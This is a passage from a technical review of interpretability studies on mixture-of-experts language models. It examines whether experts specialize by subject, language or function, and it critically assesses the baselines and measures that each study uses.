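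The researchers checked whether committees also form outside exams by running DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 samples of web text in ten languages, sorted into four language groups. Committees of one to four experts formed again, with 12 to 66 percent of the routing weight. Across the 14 layers reported for the web text, only eight of the 28 committee members had also been on the exam committee for the same layer. Random committees of the same sizes would share about one member, so some experts do recur, but most of the membership depends on the kind of input. Membership also depends on how many experts the model runs per token. When the researchers made OLMoE run six instead of eight, the new committees kept only 39 percent of the original members.

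Removing a committee did a lot of damage. Before any removal, DeepSeek-V2-Lite got 39 percent of the exam questions right and gave no answer to 3 percent.

| Layer with its committee removed | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

With layer 26's committee removed, only about 5 percent of the model's answers were correct, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. The model had probably lost some of its ability to produce a usable answer, in addition to any knowledge. Yan Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare these results with the effect of removing random experts or equally active ones from outside the committee. Without that comparison, the experiment does not show that committee members matter more than other experts.

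### Strengthening the experts for a subject

If some experts specialize in mathematics, giving them more weight might make a model better at it. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, tried this in ten models with 3.8 billion to 120 billion parameters. They first estimated how strongly each token of a question affected the model's loss and labeled the most influential ones domain-specific. They then scored each expert $e$ for the domain $D$:

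$$g(e) = P(e \mid D)\,\bigl[P(\text{domain-specific} \mid e) - P(\text{common} \mid e)\bigr]$$

The first factor is the expert's selection rate on the domain, and the bracket is the share of influential tokens among those it receives minus the share of other tokens. An expert that runs on 20 percent of mathematics tokens, 60 percent of them influential, scores $0.2 \times (0.6 - 0.4) = 0.04$. Tripling the router weight of the highest-scoring expert improved performance on a sample of mathematics questions in all ten models, by 3 to 45 percent. The researchers conclude that every model contains at least one expert specific to mathematics.

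The test does not establish that conclusion. The score compares tokens only within mathematics, so an expert that handled the most informative words in every kind of question could score just as highly. The researchers also compared the modified models with the original ones, rather than with models in which they had strengthened a random expert.

Other results in the same study cast doubt on the subject label. The original gpt-oss-120b scored 50.2 percent on chemistry questions. Strengthening its supposed chemistry experts raised this to 79.2 percent, but an earlier method that strengthens experts associated with step-by-step thinking reached 78.0, so nearly all of the gain was available without selecting experts for chemistry. In gpt-oss-20b, strengthening the top five or ten biology experts lowered the biology score from 76.4 percent to between 73 and 74, while strengthening the top 20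 raised it to 78.7. Multiplying the weights of those 20 by 0.1 should have weakened them and, if they were essential to biology, lowered the score, but the model scored 77.0.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, separated experts that the router favors on a task from those that strongly affect the answer. They studied Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE on recognizing emotions in television dialogue, MMLU, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They identified the first kind, domain experts, with the score

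$$S_i(D) = \bigl(1 - H_i(D)\bigr)\,A_i(D)$$

where $A_i(D)$ is how often expert $i$ runs on the task and $H_i(D)$ is the average of $-p\ln p$, with $p$ the weight the router gives the expert. The second factor does most of the work, because $-p\ln p$ never exceeds 0.37 and the first factor therefore stays between 0.63 and 1. To find the second kind, driver experts, they changed an expert's router score by a fixed amount and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved.

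Most of the experts that ran belonged to neither kind. Hu and colleagues then multiplied each kind's router scores by a factor such as 0.8 and measured how many points of accuracy the models lost.

| Model | GSM8K, domain experts weakened | GSM8K, driver experts weakened | MMLU, domain experts weakened | MMLU, driver experts weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 2.0 | 4.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 3.3 | 8.8 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
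| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.8 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

On GSM8K, weakening the driver experts did more than twice as much damage in every model as weakening the domain experts, so the experts that the router used most on mathematics were not the most important ones. There was no consistent difference on MMLU. The results for strengthening experts are harder to trust. On GSM8K, the reported accuracies for strengthened domain and driver experts are identical to four decimal places in all three models, although weakening the two groups had clearly different effects. Like the study of ten models, this one did not include randomly chosen experts for comparison. The tasks, such as recognizing an emotion in a line of dialogue and solving an arithmetic problem, also differ in format as well as subject.

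### Preferences for a language

Language is easier to separate from subject matter, because researchers can give a model the same text in two languages. Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, used 1,300 matched pieces of Hebrew and English text, drawn mostly from translated TED talks. They compared Qwen3-30B-A3B with Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, which replaces most attention layers with another way of combining information across positions. Both have 128 experts per MoE layer that the router can choose from. If $a_{\text{he}}$ and $a_{\text{en}}$ are an expert's average router weights on Hebrew and English, its language specificity index is

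$$\frac{a_{\text{he}} - a_{\text{en}}}{a_{\text{he}} + a_{\text{en}}}$$

They counted an expert as preferring Hebrew if its score was above 0.1 and English if it was below −0.1. At either cutoff, one language gets about 22 percent more weight than the other. They also trained both models further on a mixture of 60 percent Hebrew and 40 percent English.

| Model | Prefer Hebrew | Prefer English | Shared |
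|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, original | 28 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen3, after further training | 22 | 19 | 87 |
| Nemotron, original | 18 | 16 | 94 |
| Nemotron, after further training | 0 | 1 | 127 |

These counts may miss strong preferences in individual layers. The researchers averaged the index over experts with the same number in different layers, but those experts are unrelated. If Expert 5 strongly preferred Hebrew in one layer and English in another, the average could classify it as shared.

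Their comparison of whole layers avoids this problem. In each layer, Bar Joseph and colleagues listed how much each expert ran on Hebrew and on English and computed the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when the languages use the experts in the same proportions. The similarity averaged 0.72 in the original Qwen3 and 0.82 in Nemotron, and was lowest in the deepest layers. In those layers, the original models also sent Hebrew to fewer experts than they did English. Further training raised Nemotron's average to 0.96. The original Qwen3 had a similar pattern for Japanese, with 25 experts preferring Japanese, 36 preferring English and 67 shared.

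These results are better evidence of a preference than most results on subject matter, because the content was the same in both languages. Language is also easier for a router to detect, since almost any Hebrew word is recognizable as Hebrew, while a word like "the" is no help in telling a legal text from a medical one. Further training can change such preferences a good deal, so an auditor could not assume that a language label still held after fine-tuning.

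### Why similar hidden states get similar experts

Xi Wang and colleagues explain topical routing without assuming that the router looks for topics. The router computes its scores by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix $W_r$. For two hidden states $x$ and $y$, the difference in scores is

$$W_r x - W_r y = W_r(x - y)$$

A matrix can stretch a vector only by a limited factor. If $\lVert W_r \rVert$ stands for the largest factor by which $W_r$ stretches any vector, then

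$$\lVert W_r x - W_r y \rVert \le \lVert W_r \rVert\,\lVert x - y \rVert$$

Suppose the largest factor is 2 and two hidden states are 0.1 apart. Their lists of scores are then at most 0.2 apart, and the gap between any two experts' scores can change by at most about 0.28 (0.2 times the square root of two). If, for one state, the lowest-scoring expert the router picked scored 1 higher than the next expert, the router must pick the same experts for the other state. If the margin was only 0.1, it might pick different ones. Similar hidden states therefore always get similar scores, but not always the same experts.

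This bound allows for the worst possible direction, including directions in which real hidden states hardly ever differ. The researchers therefore derived a tighter one. Let $\Pi$ be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector lying along the $r$ main directions of the hidden states in a sample of text. The difference $x - y$ is the sum of the part that $\Pi$ keeps and the part it discards, and the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. This gives

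$$\lVert W_r(x-y) \rVert \le \lVert W_r\Pi \rVert\,\lVert \Pi(x-y) \rVert + \lVert W_r(I-\Pi)(x-y) \rVert$$

where $I - \Pi$ gives the discarded part. If the main directions capture nearly all the differences between hidden states, the last term is small. The first term then depends on how strongly the router responds to directions that the text uses.

When 1,200 of the 2,048 directions in DeepSeek-V2-Lite were kept, the discarded part was close to zero for most pairs of tokens. But the tighter bound was only slightly lower than the simple one, and the actual differences in scores were far below both. Even a small discarded part can change the router's choice when experts are nearly tied. In a separate test on mathematical text, removing the minor directions rarely changed the router's first choice, but keeping only 1,200 directions changed its sixth choice for more than 40 percent of tokens.

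For five models, Xi Wang and colleagues took pairs of tokens from 16 web documents and plotted the distance between their hidden states against the distance between their router scores. The points formed a triangle. Pairs with close hidden states always had close scores, while pairs with distant hidden states could have either close or distant scores. Distant hidden states can have close scores because the router produces far fewer numbers than it takes in. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's router turns 2,048 numbers into 64 scores, so a hidden state can change in at least 1,984 independent directions without affecting any score. The paper's abstract calls similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but the plot supports only the claim that it is sufficient.

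The researchers found much the same pattern in whole documents. Among 100 general web documents and 100 mathematical ones, those with more similar average hidden states used more similar experts. Pairs with one document of each kind tended to have less similar hidden states. Experts can therefore divide text by topic when the topics' hidden states are far apart and the router responds to the directions that separate them. Training also affects whether the router responds to those directions, and Xi Wang and colleagues suggest that balancing expert use over small batches can prevent a router from learning them.

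### Three cases where routing does not follow the subject

Xi Wang and colleagues studied how three MoE models route solutions that 60 reasoning models wrote to 30 problems from HMMT February 2025, a mathematics competition. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 percent of the routing in each MoE model, then compared these sets across solutions. The sets overlapped by about 60 percent both when different reasoning models solved the same problem and when the same reasoning model solved different problems. The overlap was much higher when one reasoning model solved the same problem repeatedly. A reasoning model's way of writing therefore affected routing about as much as the choice of problem did.

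Whether a 60 percent overlap is high depends on the size of the sets. If each set contained half of the experts, two random sets would overlap by 33 percent. If the router used all experts equally, each set would contain 80 percent of them, and two random sets would overlap by 67 percent. The comparison between conditions is therefore more informative than the 60 percent figure. The comparison covers only competition mathematics, so it does not show that a legal text and a mathematical one would overlap as much.

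In the second case, they gave Ling-mini, another MoE model, three pairs of requests. One pair asked about different concepts in the same style, one asked for the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, and one asked for competition problems to be solved in different languages. While the model read the requests, expert use was almost identical within each pair. While it wrote its answers, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the similarity during reading did not predict which. Recording routing only on prompts could therefore miss most of the difference.

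In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question of 411 tokens and a 2,500-token passage on the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts. The researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing them by how often they ran on one hand-written paragraph. The loss on prompts about four different topics rose by less than 10 percent. It rose substantially when the text included answers, so the removed experts mattered once the model began to respond.

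Xi Wang and colleagues suspect that the late layers were already preparing the response. The model tends to open its reasoning with stock phrases such as "We need to", whatever the request. Consistent with this explanation, removing the standard formatting around the prompt reduced the effect, and ERNIE-4.5, which was not trained to reason before answering, showed no comparable effect. If they are right, the end of a prompt is a particularly poor place to look for topical routing in a model like this. The standing-committee study usually examined that position, but it used other models and also found committees in early layers.

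### What selection counts can settle

Counts of how often the router selects each expert can show that two bodies of text use different experts, as arXiv and general web text do in OLMoE. They can also show that an expert is not reserved for medicine, if it runs no more often on medical text than on other text. They are much less useful for showing that the subject caused a difference, because documents on different subjects also differ in vocabulary, format and style.

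Common words can hide a division by topic. Suppose a layer sends each token to one expert, and half the tokens in any text are words such as "the" and "of" that go to the same few experts. The other half are specialist terms, and legal terms go to entirely different experts from medical ones. Law and medicine would then share half their routing when all tokens are counted, but none when only specialist terms are counted. In the standing-committee study, common words and question words did converge on committee members. But terms from chemistry, biomedicine and finance spread over many experts depending on context, rather than going to a few experts for each subject.

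Counts also ignore router weights, so the expert that ran on nearly all arXiv tokens might have had the highest weight every time or only the eighth highest. The standing-committee study averaged the weights instead, but it did not measure the experts' contributions.

The subject labels may be too coarse. A count by subject can only find the subjects that the researcher chose in advance, and an expert may respond to text that cuts across them. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to examine in more detail what experts respond to, and it labels one expert "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics". A count by subject might show that this expert has a weak preference for religion and another for games, without showing what connects them.

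## What one expert does when examined feature by feature

An OLMoE expert with an average load processes one token in eight, so a short description is unlikely to cover everything it does. Four studies from 2026 analyzed experts in finer units than a document's subject, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Herbst and colleagues conclude that an expert performs a narrow task, while Lasy and colleagues conclude that it handles several small, unrelated topics. *SAE Interprets MoE* assigns experts to subfields such as Java programming and geometry. Zhou and colleagues find that the neurons for a subject are spread over experts that also handle other subjects. The four studies measured different parts of an expert's work, so several of these conclusions can be true at once.

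### Probing for neurons that track one concept

Herbst and colleagues first tested whether neurons inside experts are cleaner than neurons in dense models. They took six MoE and six dense models and 58 concepts, such as whether a token is a verb, belongs to the denominator of a LaTeX fraction, or calls a function in code. For each concept and each feed-forward block, they followed these steps:

1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without. If the block is an expert, keep only the tokens that the router sent to it.
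2. Find the $k$ neurons whose average activation differs most between tokens with and without the concept, for values of $k$ from 1 to 64.
3. Train a simple classifier on those $k$ neurons using three-quarters of the tokens, and test it on the rest.

They scored the classifier by

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of its positive answers that are correct, and the recall $R$ is the share of the true positives that it finds. For every concept they kept the best layer of a dense model and the best expert in any layer of an MoE model. With a single neuron, the MoE models often scored close to 1 and the dense models did clearly worse. The gap narrowed as $k$ grew. OLMoE beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token, and models with sparser routing did better than Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts. The researchers conclude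 that sparse routing gives neurons fewer jobs.

Keeping the best result favors the MoE models because they have far more blocks. The dense Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, while Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts. An average expert also receives only one token in 16, so its classifier is tested on about 78 tokens instead of 1,250. Suppose every classifier in both models had a true accuracy of 80 percent and made independent errors. The best of the 36 would score about 82 percent by chance, and the best of the 6,144 about 95 percent. Sparser models in the study tend to have more experts and smaller test sets, so chance could also produce part of the trend with sparsity.

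Filtering the tokens gives the MoE model another advantage, because it can unbalance the sample. If nine-tenths of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept, a classifier that always predicts yes gets an $F_1$ of 0.95. The router has also already sorted the tokens to some extent, and inneratom-ai's experiment, described earlier, suggests that sorting alone can make neurons look selective. A fairer comparison would sort the dense model's tokens into as many groups as the MoE model has experts, and score the dense model on its best group too. Until someone runs this comparison, the probes show that an MoE model usually has some expert with a neuron that tracks the concept among the tokens that expert receives, but not that a typical neuron in an expert responds to fewer concepts than one in a dense model.

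### Labels from an expert's strongest moments

Herbst and colleagues then labeled whole experts automatically. They ran each model on 2 million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, split into 32-token excerpts. For each expert, they scored every excerpt by the largest contribution the expert made to any token in it, and kept the 40 highest-scoring. A language model read 20 of these, together with the words that the expert's output promoted most, and wrote a label of up to 12 words. In a second call, the language model judged whether the label fitted each of 20 other excerpts, ten from the remaining high-scoring ones and ten on which other experts in the layer had been active.

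The researchers labeled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of two other models. Most labels scored an $F_1$ above 0.8. Always answering yes would score 0.67, because half the excerpts were positive.

The label and the test both come from excerpts where the expert is most active. An average OLMoE expert would process about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens, and 40 excerpts contain at most 1,280 tokens, about 0.5 percent of those 250,000. A high score therefore means that the label fits the expert's peak activity, but it may not describe what the expert does the rest of the time.

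Some of the failed labels were correct but too narrow. The model labelled one expert in OLMoE's last layer as predicting verbs of achievement and overcoming, but the expert promoted all kinds of verbs after words like "can" and "to", including "pull", "call" and "raise". The label fitted only one positive excerpt in ten and no negative ones, so its precision was 1.0, its recall 0.1 and its $F_1$ 0.18. In another case, 11 of the 20 excerpts contained "i.e.", and the resulting label about abbreviations missed file paths, web addresses and the beginnings of ordinary words.

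A further test checked whether labels predict what experts do on new text. A language model wrote 20 prompts for each of 30 OLMoE experts, using only the expert's label. Each prompt had a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, whose score it should raise. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The researchers ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each one's output directly raised the target's score. In most cases the labeled expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. It did not run in 80 percent of cases on prompts written for other experts.

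Both figures need a baseline. Only eight experts run on each token, so an expert that runs and raises the target's score at all will usually be in the top eight. An expert chosen at random would be idle on 87.5 percent of tokens, so an idle rate of 80 percent is no better than chance. But the same experts ran consistently on prompts written from their own labels and often ranked first, and this contrast is good evidence that the labels predict what the experts do on new text. The researchers measured direct contributions without removing any expert, so the test cannot show whether the model needed them.

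### Varied inputs and narrow outputs

An expert can receive many kinds of token and still do one thing with them. To compare the two sides, Herbst and colleagues grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens, with between 10 and 5,000 clusters. For each expert they computed the distribution $P$ of its tokens over the clusters and compared it with the layer's average distribution $Q$:

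$$S = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\Vert\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The score runs from 0, for an expert that matches the layer's average, to 1, for an expert that shares no clusters with it. If a layer used two clusters equally and an expert used only one of them, the expert would score 0.31.

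The researchers calculated this score once for the tokens that the router sent to an expert and once for the tokens that the expert's output promoted. With 5,000 clusters, the LaTeX bracket closer scored only 0.065 on its inputs but 0.349 on its outputs. An expert in layer 9 that handles fragments of Asian and African names scored higher on its inputs (0.176) than on its outputs (0.130). The input score depends only on the tokens themselves, so a letter C inside a formula counts the same as a C anywhere else. The bracket closer could therefore still run mainly inside LaTeX despite its low input score.

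In late layers, output scores were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with ten. A finer grouping will nearly always give a higher score, whatever the expert does, because merging clusters can hide a difference between two distributions but can never create one. The increase is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that experts perform narrow tasks and do not represent broad domains. The bracket closer's score of 0.049 with ten clusters is more informative, because this expert has almost no preference among broad groups of vocabulary but strongly prefers a few particular tokens, as one would expect of an expert that performs a narrow operation.

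### Unrelated topics in one expert

Text contains far more small topics than a layer with 32 or 64 experts has experts, so some experts must handle several. Lasy and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses about how these topics are grouped. Under the domain specialization hypothesis, an expert handles related topics, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery. Under the superposed specialization hypothesis, named after the superposition of features in neurons, it handles topics with little connection, such as bruises and diodes.

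They offer two arguments for the second arrangement. One is that two jobs in the same expert, like features that share neurons, interfere with each other only if a single token needs both. A token about a bruise seldom needs anything to do with diodes, but two medical topics are more likely to come up together and would then compete for the same neurons.

The other argument is about the load-balancing loss. A document tends to stay on one subject, so if the loss covers only a small amount of text at a time, that text may be mostly medical, and the router must still spread it over all the experts. Every expert then receives some medicine, some law and so on. This argument is weaker when the loss covers more text. OLMoE's training batches had about 4 million tokens, or 1,000 passages of 4,000 tokens each, and a batch of that size would normally include many subjects.

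To test the hypotheses, the researchers used sparse autoencoders that break down the hidden state before it enters the layer. They looked for the latents that do most to get an expert selected. If $s_i$ is expert $i$'s router score and $\tau_i$ is the score it has to beat, its margin is

$$m_i = s_i - \tau_i$$

In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and two experts per token, Expert 2 has a margin of 1 and Expert 3 has a margin of −1. Lasy and colleagues estimated how far each latent raised an expert's margin and favored latents that did so mainly on tokens where the expert was selected. They assigned each latent to at most one expert, then had a language model describe each expert's top 20 latents. Finally, they grouped the descriptions of all latents into about 50 clusters by meaning.

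If an expert had one topic, its 20 latents would fall into one cluster. If the latents were assigned at random to 50 equal clusters, they would fall into about 16.6 of them on average. An expert's latents fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE, so most experts respond to many kinds of input.

This result is less favorable to the interference argument. If training put topics in the same expert because they were unrelated, the latents should be at least as scattered as random ones, but they are less scattered. Related topics seem somewhat more likely than chance to share an expert, though each expert also handles many unrelated ones. The cluster count also ignores how evenly the latents are spread across clusters. An expert with ten of its 20 latents in one cluster and each of the other ten in a separate cluster would occupy 11 clusters,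 close to the observed average, even though half of its latents would share a topic.

The researchers ran a coarser test on about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, including GitHub, arXiv and PubMed. For three layers of gpt-oss-20b, they computed each expert's enrichment for each part. This model runs four of its 32 experts per token, so an expert with an average load could reach an enrichment of 8. Most values were close to 1, although a few experts were clearly enriched for GitHub or arXiv. The experts in this model are therefore not divided by Pile source, though Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that they could still be divided in ways that cut across those sources. OLMoE's selection counts, described in the previous section, showed much stronger preferences, but they come from a different model and different text, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

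### How well an explanation predicts selection

Lasy and colleagues built their labeling method, RouterInterp, on the assumption that an expert has several unrelated functions. For each of the 45 latents that best explain an expert's selection, the method collects passages where the latent is active and the expert runs, and others where the latent is active but the expert does not. A language model reads both kinds of passages and writes one description, merging similar functions and keeping unrelated ones separate.

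A second language model then used the description to guess which of 100 passages contained tokens that went to the expert. Fifteen did, a share close to the 12.5 percent of tokens that an average expert receives in these two models. The table shows the average $F_1$; always answering yes would score 0.26.

| Source of the explanation | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of tokens that often go to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
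| Excerpts with the expert's largest contributions | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The middle row uses the labeling method of Herbst and colleagues, whose own scores were mostly above 0.8. Their scores differ from those here mainly because the tests differ. Their positive excerpts were the ones where the expert responded most strongly, and they made up half the sample. Here the positives were ordinary passages and made up 15 percent. The scoring instructions here were also stricter. On OLMoE, 19 percent of the labels from the older method scored zero because they were too narrow to fit any of the expert's passages. A label of this kind can therefore describe an expert's strongest responses well but its ordinary passages poorly.

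RouterInterp's explanations are better, but they also leave out a lot. In gpt-oss-20b, one version averaged 0.47 for precision and 0.64 for recall. An explanation with those values would find about ten of the 15 positive passages and wrongly flag about 11 of the other 85. On 150 examples, the model that did the scoring gave the same answer as a human rater 86 percent of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81 percent of the time.

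One explanation of an expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b lists injuries such as bruises and blisters, code and formal notation, the last parts of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes and resistors. Going from 25 to 45 latents made the average explanation about 90 tokens longer but raised the score by only 0.03.

The latents contain more information about selection than the written explanations do. In a separate test on individual tokens, classifiers that read the latents directly predicted selection with an average $F_1$ of 0.73 in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for token statistics. The classifiers needed many latents. In layer 20, they scored 0.28 with only the strongest latent on each token and 0.75 with the strongest 32. The researchers take this as further evidence that experts have several functions. It is weaker evidence than the clusters, because the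 router adds up evidence from the whole hidden state, and recognizing even a single topic might require many latents.

### Splitting a layer's output among its experts

The latents in RouterInterp describe a layer's input. *SAE Interprets MoE* instead trains a sparse autoencoder on the experts' output, which makes it possible to calculate each expert's contribution to each latent.

Write $u_j$ for the output of expert $j$ and $g_j$ for its router weight. The layer's output is $y = \sum_j g_j u_j$. The autoencoder computes the activation of latent $i$ by multiplying $y$ by a learned vector $e_i$ and adding a constant $b_i$, and then keeps only the 100 strongest latents. For a latent that it keeps, the activation is

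$$f_i = e_i \cdot y + b_i = \sum_j g_j\,(e_i \cdot u_j) + b_i$$

Apart from the constant, every term belongs to exactly one expert, so the split is exact. Suppose three experts run with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the products $e_i \cdot u_j$ are 2, 4 and −1. Multiplying each weight by its product gives terms of 1.0, 1.2 and −0.2. The researchers drop negative terms, because a strong enough negative term switches a latent off and therefore never appears in the data. The remaining terms add up to 2.2, so the first two experts' shares are 45 and 55 percent.

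The analysis covered layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million latents per layer and 1.5 billion tokens of text. An expert dominates a latent if its average share is at least 20 percent. In the three layers, 57.4, 62.1 and 56.7 percent of latents, respectively, had exactly one dominant expert, and between 85 and 93 percent had one or two.

The study compares the 20 percent threshold with an equal split among all 128 experts, which would give each of them 0.8 percent. That baseline is too low for a latent that responds to one kind of context, because the router may send almost all of those tokens to the same eight experts, and an equal split among eight would give each one 12.5 percent. The highest router weight in layer 30 averages 23 percent, so an expert could pass the threshold through its router weight alone. Comparing the largest contribution with the largest router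 weight on each token gives better evidence. In layer 30, the largest contribution averaged 51 percent of the total, more than twice the largest router weight. Some of that gap would appear even for a random direction, because it would line up better with some experts' outputs than with others', but the study does not report how much.

Different experts dominated mostly different latents. This is almost inevitable, because each latent had only a few dominant experts. If those experts were chosen at random, two experts would share about 0.2 percent of their combined latents, and the observed average in layer 30 was 0.16 percent. But twenty pairs shared more than 5 percent, and in 19 of them (95 percent) both experts belonged to the same broad domain, compared with 12.8 percent of all pairs.

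GPT-5.5, a language model, produced the domains. For each expert in layer 30, it described up to 2,000 of the latents that the expert dominated and wrote a label from the most frequent words in those descriptions. It then sorted the 128 labels into 11 domains. Computing had 28 experts, mathematics and reasoning had 20, and text form, which includes punctuation, page layout and corrupted characters, had 21.

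For four of the experts, GPT-5.5 also judged whether each latent's description belonged to the expert's main theme.

| Expert | Theme | Share of its latents | Share of other experts' latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These are strong preferences, but the researchers chose these four as illustrations, and many of the other labels are more mixed, such as "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", "programming string manipulation and recipes" and "Python competitive programming and Star Wars". At least a dozen of the 128 labels join themes with no obvious connection. The labels probably understate the mixture, because GPT-5.5 had instructions to use at most nine words and to drop lighter themes if they did not all fit.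 GPT-5.5 also grouped each mixed expert by its main theme, so Expert 72 counts as a computing expert although fitness and health are prominent in the descriptions of its latents.

The exact split also depends on the autoencoder's dictionary, which reproduces the layer's output imperfectly. In layer 30, the only layer the researchers labeled, the autoencoder failed to reproduce 25 percent of the variation in the output. It missed 13 percent in layer 4 and 8 percent in layer 46.

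### Neurons for a domain across several experts

Zhou and colleagues ranked the models' own neurons instead of using learned dictionaries. They used the score described earlier, which combines routing weight, activation and output length. They studied six MoE models and nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each came in two forms, free text and multiple choice, and the ninth group was code. The researchers split each group's 128 documents into two halves.

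Each list contains the highest-scoring 6.25 percent of neurons in one layer for one half of a group, which is 6,144 of 98,304 neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Lists from two halves of the same group shared 58 to 74 percent of their neurons, depending on the model. Lists from different groups shared 15 to 24 percent. Random lists would share 6.25 percent.

In the same-group overlap, the same experts recur, and so do the same neurons within them. The top tenth of experts held between 42 and 74 percent of a group's listed neurons, so the two halves could overlap simply by drawing on the same experts. To check this, the researchers kept the number of listed neurons in each expert and calculated the overlap that random choice within the experts would produce. If both lists included 384 of an expert's 768 neurons, for example, random choice would put about 192 on both. The expected overlap was 38 percent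 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 18 percent for Qwen1.5-MoE, while the observed overlap was 66 and 58 percent, respectively.

The neurons for one group of text sit in experts that also contain neurons for others. Zhou and colleagues looked at neurons that appeared on only one group's list and used the enrichment ratio described earlier to find experts with more than their share of them. On average, 13 to 23 percent of experts were enriched for a given group, and they held 66 to 83 percent of the neurons exclusive to that group. These experts also tended to receive more of the routing on their own group's text than on other text, by 4 to 26 percentage points. As with Expert 1 in the medical example, an enriched expert may still do more for other kinds of text.

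Even when two kinds of text use the same expert, they rely on partly different neurons inside it. Routing is part of each neuron's score, so it could also create differences between groups. For example, a neuron scores zero on medical text if the router never sends medical tokens to its expert. If routing alone caused the differences, the neurons within an expert would have the same order of importance for every group. Zhou and colleagues calculated how much the groups' lists would overlap in that case. The real overlap was always lower, at between 20 and 75 percent of the calculated figure.

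The groups differ in format and language as well as subject. On average across several list lengths, the free-text and multiple-choice lists for the same category shared only 35 percent of their neurons, while lists from two halves of the same group shared 61 percent for free text and 67 percent for multiple choice. A list of "medical" neurons from exam questions would therefore include many neurons for answering exam questions. Subject or language still mattered among groups in the same format.

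### What each study measured

The main results differ in what they count and in what would have counted as no specialization.

| Study | Unit | Measure | Baseline | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues, probes | Best neuron in the best expert | $F_1$ for detecting a concept | Best layer of a dense model | Often close to 1, dense models lower |
| Herbst and colleagues, labels | An expert's strongest excerpts | $F_1$ of a short label | 0.67 for always answering yes | Mostly above 0.8 |
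| Lasy and colleagues, clusters | The 20 latents that best explain selection | Number of topic clusters | 1 for one topic, 16.6 for chance | About 11 |
| Lasy and colleagues, explanations | Ordinary passages sent to an expert | $F_1$ of a long explanation | 0.26 for always answering yes | 0.49 and 0.60 |
| *SAE Interprets MoE* | Latents of the layer's output | Each expert's share of the activation | 0.8% for an equal split among all experts, 12.5% among eight | 57–62% of latents have one dominant expert |
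| Zhou and colleagues | Neurons inside experts | Overlap of top-neuron lists | 6.25% for random lists | 58–74% within a group, 15–24% across groups |

Lasy and colleagues explain why the router selects an expert, while the labels of Herbst and colleagues and the shares in *SAE Interprets MoE* concern what the expert adds once selected. The reason for selection and the expert's effect can differ, because an expert could run in many unrelated contexts and do the same thing in each. Lasy and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that experts may group inputs that need similar processing. The bracket-closing expert fits that description fairly well, but Expert 72 does not, since its outputs concern both algorithms and fitness. Selection in unrelated contexts therefore cannot be the only reason that experts look mixed.

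### Picking out an expert and covering its work

A label that distinguishes one expert from others may be a poor summary of what that expert does. Three of the methods favor distinguishing experts over summarizing them. Herbst and colleagues use the excerpts where an expert contributes most. Lasy and colleagues assign each latent to a single expert, which removes reasons for selection that several experts share. *SAE Interprets MoE* considers only the latents that an expert dominates, so it omits the expert's smaller contributions to other latents. All three choices make experts look more distinct than they would if everything they do were counted.

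Of the latents that the Java expert dominates, 86.7 percent concern Java, so the label "Java" is an excellent way to distinguish it from other experts. But this percentage does not measure how much of the expert's work is on Java, because each latent counts once, whether it is active on one token in a million or one in a hundred.

Despite its Java label, Expert 50 would account for only about a quarter of the Java latents in a sample of 2,000 latents from each expert. It would have about 1,730 of them. The other 127 experts would average only 38 each, but together they would have about 4,800.

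### Where the studies still disagree

Herbst and colleagues call experts coherent units with one describable role, while Lasy and colleagues call them collections of unrelated topics. Both groups studied OLMoE, so a difference between models cannot explain the disagreement. For selection, the evidence favors the second view, because short labels describing a single role predicted ordinary routing poorly. For contribution, the question is open, because none of the four studies added up everything an expert contributes and measured how much of it belongs to the main theme. If the bracket closer made 90 percent of its total contribution inside LaTeX, its label would be a fair summary despite the varied tokens it receives, but if the figure were 20 percent, the label would describe a specialty within a much broader role.

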